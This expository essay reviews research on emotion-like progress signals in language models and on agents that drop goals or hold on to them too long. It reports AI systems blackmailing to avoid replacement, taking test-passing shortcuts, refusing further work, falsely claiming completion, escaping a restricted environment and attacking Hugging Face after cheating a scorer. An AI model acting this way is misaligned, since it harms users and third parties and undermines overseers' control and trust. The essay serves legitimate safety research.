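If affect reflects the rate of progress, as Carver and Scheier proposed for people, a language model trained on human writing might have a similar signal among its representations of emotion. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotion in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories in which a character experiences one of 171 emotions. They then computed one direction per emotion by averaging the model's activations over that emotion's stories, subtracting the average across emotions, and removing patterns that also occur in neutral text. They stress that these directions don't imply that the model feels anything.

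Steering changed which tasks the model preferred. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs from a list of 64 activities and summarised the choices as Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. They then steered the model while it read the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" direction raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with a rival would win about 77% of them after the "blissful" change and about 15% after the "hostile" one.

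A positive signal attached to an option therefore made the model more likely to choose it. This is closer to the momentum account, in which a promising goal becomes more attractive, than to coasting. But the model was choosing between descriptions and had done no work on either activity, so the result doesn't show what the same signal would do halfway through a task.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same study, describes one test in which the model had to write programs under requirements that no honest solution could meet, such as adding up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Activity along the "desperate" direction rose after each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the general problem, and fell once the shortcut had passed. Steering toward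 "desperate" made such shortcuts more common, and steering toward "calm" made them less common.

The same two directions had similar effects on blackmail. An early version of the model played an office assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it used blackmail in 22% of runs. Steering toward "desperate" raised this rate, while steering toward "calm" lowered it.

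The effect of "calm" on shortcuts comes closest here to evidence about a positive signal during work. It suggests that such a signal needn't make a model careless, but it doesn't show whether the model became more or less persistent. A model that takes no shortcut on an impossible task might report the problem, quit silently or keep trying until its budget runs out, and the shortcut rate doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. A shortcut is also ambiguous, because the model has given up on writing the program the user wanted but is still trying to pass the tests.

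The label "desperate" doesn't identify the underlying quantity either. After a failed attempt, progress is slower than required, the outcome may be worse than predicted, and success looks less likely, so all three formulas for affect in the simulations could give more negative values. The direction also became active when Claude noticed in a long coding session that it was using up its token budget, which is also consistent with all three. To separate the three, an experimenter could cause an unexpected failure in a task that is still well ahead of schedule.

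The directions don't form a simple scale from bad to good. Reducing activity along the "nervous" direction increased blackmail, although nervousness is unpleasant. Moderate steering toward anger also increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. "Calm" and "desperate" differ in arousal (how agitated a state is) as well as in pleasantness. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) reports that when models and agents are steered along pleasantness, arousal and dominance, these dimensions overlap too much to separate their effects cleanly.

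It is also unclear how much the words in the original stories reveal about the emotion. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, replaced the language model's activations with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers based on which words tend to occur together. He averaged the vectors of all the words in each story, ignoring their order. For twelve emotions, these averages ranked a story about a given emotion above a story about another one 84% to 88% of the time, although the stories never named the emotion. He used stories from a replication because the originals weren't public.

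Reading an emotion from a story is thus weak evidence that a network represents more than word associations. But Barenholtz's comparison doesn't cover the steering results. Sofroniew and colleagues also tested prompts that differed only in a number, such as the dose of a painkiller a user had taken, and found that the "afraid" direction became more active as the dose became dangerous.

These directions track the emotion relevant to the text at that moment. When Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions, and may return to the assistant's own situation afterwards. Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotional state that persists in the model's activity, though the model can attend to earlier parts of the text. It would probably have to do the same to recover a lead built up over hours of work.

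### Telling a model how much is left

Changing the model's instructions is less precise than steering but easier to control. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, had a 30-billion-parameter coding model repair 136 short programs, four times under each condition. In their main experiment, the limit was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. They told some agents about this limit and gave others an irrelevant sentence of similar length, saying that the task was part of a batch of evaluations.

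| Condition | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| No tight limit, no extra sentence | 73.5% |
| Limit, no extra sentence | 53.5% |
| Limit, irrelevant sentence | 60.7% |
| Limit, agent told about it | 57.9% |

Telling agents their budget helped slightly less than giving them an irrelevant sentence, though the difference could easily be chance. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, telling agents their budget would have appeared to help. A countdown of the remaining tokens on every turn didn't help either. Agents repaired 58.0% of programs with the countdown and 58.7% with a neutral message instead.

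Apart from solving the task, these agents could end a run early only by sending three replies without any code. The experiment therefore shows that information about the budget didn't improve results, but it provides little evidence about whether this information makes agents quit.

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents could decide when to stop searching and answer. When researchers stated a budget, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters tended to answer at the deadline, whatever they had found. Doubling the budget made them over-persist. Their answers moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth, and they made about twice as many calls to a source that wasn't working, but they succeeded no more often.

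Larger models don't always use all the time they have. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research projects in which the agents could check their tokens, computing budget and clock at any time. Both agents left more than half of their budget for API calls unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. The study had no comparison in which agents lacked the time and budget information, so that information may not have affected this decision.

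To calculate its lead, an agent that is shown its budget must also estimate how much work remains. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by having five frontier models predict, at each step, a range for the budget they would still need. The models were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks that were unlikely to succeed. A model with this bias could conclude that it is ahead of schedule when it is behind.

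Poor budgeting can also lead to either kind of mistake on the same benchmark. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), 21 of 60 runs used up their 5 million tokens before the agent submitted its work, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often declared the task complete early on. Some of the runs that hit the limit improved substantially when the researchers let them continue.

*R³-Bench* (2026) comes closest to testing how models divide effort between goals. Models work on several problems with one shared budget and can move resources between them as they receive feedback. Carver expected people in this situation to ease off on whatever is going well, but the models often kept to their original strategy despite the feedback. When the budget was tight, they mostly missed solvable problems because they had used too much of it on others. When it was looser, they more often stopped after using too little.

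The feedback in *R³-Bench* reflects actual progress, so it can't isolate the effect of being told that a goal is ahead. Thürmer and colleagues solved this problem in a study of people by assigning the feedback at random, and their design could also work for language models. An agent would divide one budget between two coding tasks, and the harness would randomly report that one task was ahead of the usual pace, report that it was behind, or show an irrelevant message. If the report changed the agent's behaviour, researchers with access to its activations could test whether removing the report's effect on a progress direction also removed the change in behaviour.

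## Observed agents: the safety risks of dropping a goal and of holding on to it

Suppose a clinic asks an agent to update its fire alarm software. The agent has to switch the alarm off, install the update, test it and switch the alarm back on. It must not open any patient records, and it should check the alarm every hour for the following week.

If the agent stops for good after the third of four steps, the clinic has no alarm. This state is more dangerous than the starting point, but a progress measure that counts steps would put it at Φ = 0.75. A reward for partial completion would have the same flaw.

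The agent could also report that the update works without having tested it, drop the hourly checks after three quiet days, or lose track of the rule about patient records while it carries on with the update. The evidence for these four harms varies. In tests, agents have left work half-finished and falsely claimed to have completed it, and OpenAI has observed agents breaking a constraint while pursuing their task. The concern that an agent will stop monitoring after a quiet period rests mainly on argument, though one test produced something similar.

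### Giving up on a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested whether language models could keep a simple simulated vending machine business going. An agent starts with $500, orders snacks by e-mail, gets a second agent to stock the machine, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. The table shows how long the agents kept selling.

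| | Average net worth at the end | Worst run | Days until sales stopped | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50% |

Most failures began with a small misunderstanding. A supplier's e-mail gave a delivery date, and the agent tried to stock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but in its shortest run Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed. The business had not actually closed, so the daily fee continued. The agent tried to report the fee to the FBI as a crime and refused to do any more work, although it still had most of its money.

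Gemini 2.0 Flash also wrote that its business had failed. Hundreds of messages later, it noticed the date on the delivery e-mail, stocked the machine and made some sales, so it had not abandoned its goal.

A full memory doesn't explain these failures on its own. The correlation between the day an agent's memory filled up and the day its sales stopped was only 0.17. In the runs that Backlund and Petersson describe in detail, the agents gave up because they misread a delay as a failure, not because they were ahead.

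Other runs look more like coasting. In its best run, o3-mini sometimes only waited for the next day and did not restock. Without the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than it did with the fee and seemed to get stuck waiting. In theory, a penalty per step discourages slack, and this result is consistent with that, although the fee was part of the simulation and not a training reward. But there were only five runs per setting, and the agents had no schedule to be ahead of.

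These idle periods are also the closest evidence here about agents dropping monitoring duties, but the comparison is loose. An empty vending machine stops earning money, while a fire alarm that nobody checks may seem fine for years.

Newer models seem to keep going for longer. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a successor in which agents run the business for a simulated year and must handle adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands. In a competitive version, Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The rules differ too much to compare this directly with the 2025 results. A final balance also doesn't show whether an agent neglected its machine for a month, and *AutoVend* (2026) notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

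### How often agents stop too soon

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified the failures in 1,642 traces (step-by-step records of runs) from systems in which several language-model agents work together. Agents not recognising when to stop made up 12.4% of the failures, twice the share of premature termination (6.2%). Incorrect checks of the result made up another 9.1%.

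The study's three main groups of failures add up to 100%, so the figures are shares of all failures and don't measure how many runs ended early. The shares also depend on which other failures the researchers counted. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared Cemri and colleagues' classification with a broader one and found that 63% of the failures collected from the code-sharing site GitHub were of types that Cemri and colleagues didn't list.

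Incorrect checks matter because they can lead an agent to claim completion falsely. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) looked for them in investigations by newer models. They occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones for Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. An incorrect check is therefore a sign that a run may have failed, but it can also occur in a successful run.

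Dividing work among several agents may make them less likely to stop early but more likely to get stuck. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) found that single agents stopped before completing or checking their work more often than teams did on two benchmarks whose steps depend little on each other. The paper attributes this to the growing amount of text an agent has to keep track of. On coding benchmarks with long chains of dependent steps, teams were more likely to get stuck in cycles that blocked all progress.

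Recent models still leave many tasks incomplete. According to Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had a pass rate of 28.0% on 30 Android development tasks, but its runs got 82.2% of the way to a complete solution on average. If a solved task counts as 100% complete, the failed runs got about 75% of the way. These figures don't show whether the agent stopped early or tried to finish and made mistakes.

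### Drifting to another goal

An agent can also keep working but pursue the wrong goal. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied this "goal drift" in a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions give it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Each quarter it buys and sells stocks, some suited to this goal and others to a competing one, such as maximising profit. It also receives news articles and e-mails that contain arguments for the competing goal but no orders to adopt it.

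The drift score compares an agent under pressure with the same agent left alone:

drift = share of budget invested in the right stocks without pressure − share invested in them under pressure

If the agent invests 80% of its budget in the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. A negative result counts as zero.

Arike and colleagues ran each of four models 20 times. After 30 quarters, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a simple instruction to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with a simple instruction to minimise emissions. A firmer instruction, which called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal", almost eliminated drift.

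In another experiment, the agent first had to pursue profit as a means to its main goal of cutting emissions. Once the fund met a certain condition, the agent was supposed to return to that goal and sell its polluting stocks. The researchers fixed the time of this switch in advance, so the agent's performance didn't affect it. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially when the profit phase lasted 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its main goal even after 64 quarters, though it sometimes kept a few of the polluting stocks.

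Agents generally drifted more through inaction (keeping the old stocks) than through buying the wrong new ones. An agent that keeps the old stocks is persisting too long with a subgoal it has finished, and so neglects its main goal. The same behaviour can therefore be an example of both safety risks.

Drift also grew with the length of the profit phase, much as people in the fishing task became less willing to leave a fuller net. But the agents may just have been repeating themselves. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length, drift was much lower in most cases. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with a nonsense sentence, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests models copy the pattern in their transcript, whether or not the earlier behavior made progress. The researchers call the evidence suggestive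 because most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant.

They also advise against using their test to compare later models, because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) extended the test instead. Under pressure alone, GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. The study's firm instructions may have helped, but GPT-4o mini drifted despite them.

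But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version, where the goal changed after 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 did so reliably. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks, which is again drift through inaction.

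Some of this drift may come from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently only when the prompt stated that its budget included stocks it already held.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether models would drop a goal when their instructions changed. After the models had worked to maximise profit for 15 quarters, the researchers edited the original instructions to make minimising emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The researchers sent no message announcing the change, so these two models may have overlooked it.

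Low drift isn't always good. In the study's simulated emergency room, the agent's assigned goal was to put insured patients first, while messages and deaths in the queue gave it reasons to treat the sickest first. Critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. An agent with a drift score of zero would keep an uninsured patient waiting behind an insured one with a minor injury. The score measures how closely the agent follows its assigned goal, so evaluators have to judge separately whether it should follow that goal.

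All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and models released since may behave differently.

### Agents that went too far

Recent incidents show the risk of holding on to a goal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. When restrictions blocked this model, it often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways around them, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user.

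In one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a public post. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment and then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task, so their lack of persistence had been an unintended safeguard.

An agent can lose track of a constraint, or it can know about the constraint and break it anyway. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within their limits for longer. But in another case, a model wrote openly that it was working around a security check, which better memory would probably not have prevented. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user. The company says it has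 seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access.

In a larger incident, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the attack for two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). METR (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

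The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the findings that they developed a general way to cheat within four hours, then worked for days to make the scoring program accept it. Their persistence made the incident worse, but it doesn't explain why they decided to cheat. A reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes another agent that judged the activity malicious and declined to take part.

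None of these accounts attributes the agents' behaviour to progress rewards, so any such link is conjecture. OpenAI's post doesn't mention progress rewards, and the independent investigation covered what the agents did and how they reasoned and collaborated. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted further inquiries into how such motives arise from training and deployment.

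A link between progress rewards and goal persistence is plausible if training rewards an agent for getting closer to its goal by any route. But a completion reward also encourages an agent to get past obstacles, and part of the change in behavior may come from greater skill, since earlier models failed to find weaknesses they could exploit. To separate these explanations, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with progress rewards and one without, and give both a task whose last step they don't have permission to take.

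### Agents that tire of their goals

In *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (2017), the psychologist Mark Muraven suggests that if agents persist too much, designers could give them a tendency to ease off. People rarely pursue one goal to the exclusion of everything else, and he wants designers to copy the mechanisms he thinks prevent this. He argues from research on people and reports no experiment with artificial agents.

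In his proposal, an agent has several fundamental goals that can conflict. It monitors its progress toward each of them with a signal that works like emotion in Carver and Scheier's theory, and shifts its effort accordingly. When results are slow to appear, it rewards itself for small steps so it doesn't give up too early. It also tires of a goal. The longer it suppresses its other goals, the weaker the suppression becomes, even if progress is good and nothing in its surroundings has changed.

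For example, suppose the current goal starts with a priority of 10 and loses 1 per hour, while another goal has a steady priority of 4. The agent will switch after about six hours, whether it is ahead of schedule or behind. This kind of fatigue depends only on time, unlike coasting, which requires a lead. Muraven bases this fatigue on evidence that people have limited self-control, though psychologists dispute how strong that effect is.

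Some of his other recommendations could make over-persistence worse. He advises that a blocked agent should look for another route before dropping its goal, and should be especially reluctant to drop an important one. OpenAI's model looked for another route when its restrictions blocked it. Self-reward for small steps is also risky, as the agent that rode its bicycle in circles showed.

Competing goals can also make an agent easier to manipulate. In Arike and colleagues' simulation, e-mails favouring a competing goal were enough to change what agents bought, and messages that appealed to their training to be helpful and harmless worked best. Muraven's agent might be more stable because its goals would be built in, but someone could still try to persuade it that it was neglecting one of them.

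Satisficing and set-point goals, like a thermostat's, limit persistence in another way. They are designed to let an agent ease off once a result is good enough or it has reached a target.

However, a limited target may not be enough to make an agent stop. Suppose a clinic wants at least 100 masks in its storeroom, and the agent has counted 100 but could be wrong. If the chance of a mistake is 10% and each recount cuts it to a tenth of its previous value, the first three recounts raise the chance of success by 9, 0.9 and 0.09 percentage points. An agent that maximises the chance of success always gains from another recount. If each recount carries a penalty equal to 0.1 percentage points, the agent stops after two. If the designer instead told it to accept any chance of success above 95%, it would stop after one.

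A limited target doesn't restrict how an agent reaches it. OpenAI's model only had to post a result, but it broke out of its restricted environment to do so. A satisficing agent therefore needs separate limits on which actions it may take.

Slackening is most dangerous when the goal is a safeguard. An agent whose goal is a working fire alarm has met that goal as long as the alarm works, so it has no obvious reason to keep checking. With the fatigue in the example above, it would stop checking after six hours. Muraven partly addresses this problem. He lets importance override fatigue for a time and says that an agent shouldn't be able to ignore its fundamental goals. A designer could exempt safety duties from fatigue altogether, but would have to identify them all in advance.

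A quiet period can justify fewer checks only if it is evidence that the risk is low. Suppose the agent knows that the alarm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each hour, regardless of its history. After three quiet days, the chance of failure in the next hour is still 1 in 1,000. If the agent switches from hourly to daily checks, a failure will go unnoticed for an average of 12 hours instead of half an hour. If the agent doesn't know the failure rate, three quiet days are some evidence that the rate is low, and checking slightly less often may be reasonable.

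The designer can avoid part of this problem by setting a target for the checks rather than for the state of the alarm. The agent then falls short as soon as it misses an hour. Extra checks should not count toward later hours, though, because an agent that made six checks in one hour could then skip the next five hours and still be on schedule. It does make sense to carry over a surplus of masks, because a mask delivered on Monday is still there on Tuesday.

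### Stopping without abandoning

An agent that must stop can do so in several ways, and most of them are not abandonment.

| What the agent does | During the alarm update | What an evaluator should check |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | It waits for permission to switch the alarm off, then continues | Whether the clinic is safe during the wait, and whether the agent resumes |
| Hands over | It lacks a password and passes the job to a technician | Whether the technician accepts the job and has accurate information |
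| Reports failure | It restores the old software and reports that the update failed its test | Whether the report is true and the attempt was adequate |
| Obeys a stop instruction | It stops when the manager tells it to | How soon it stops, and what it does afterwards |
| Abandons the task | It leaves the alarm off and tells nobody | The state it leaves behind, and who knows about it |

The manager may tell the agent to stop while the alarm is off. Switching the alarm back on first would protect the clinic, but an agent that can always find a reason to do one more thing before stopping isn't really under control. The clinic should decide beforehand whether restoring the alarm is part of stopping. If the agent isn't allowed to turn it back on, the agent should stop and report that the alarm is off.

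Some tests don't allow for these distinctions. *Vending-Bench* sent agents an automatic message to continue whenever they replied without using a tool. Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched for a support team before it gave up, but the simulation had none, so even an agent with a good reason to hand over the business couldn't have done so. Evaluators should also record whether the agent itself ended a run, because a pause by a monitor like OpenAI's doesn't show that the agent would have stopped by itself.

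METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates misconduct on two scales, one for how far an agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended limits and one for what it did to avoid detection. An agent that breaks out of its environment and openly reports it scores high on the first scale and low on the second. Separate scores for stopping would be useful for the same reason.

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks, 20 of which require permission they don't have. The first never stops, so it completes 80 tasks and keeps pushing against a restriction in the other 20. The second correctly hands over those 20, but also hands over 8 it could have finished, so it completes 72. The first agent has the higher success rate. But if each unnecessary handover takes an hour of someone's time, and each of the first agent's 20 futile runs has a 5% chance of causing a breach that takes 1,000 hours to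 repair, the first agent's mistakes take 1,000 hours on average and the second's take 8. If the 8 tasks were alarm checks and nobody took them over, however, the second agent could be more dangerous.
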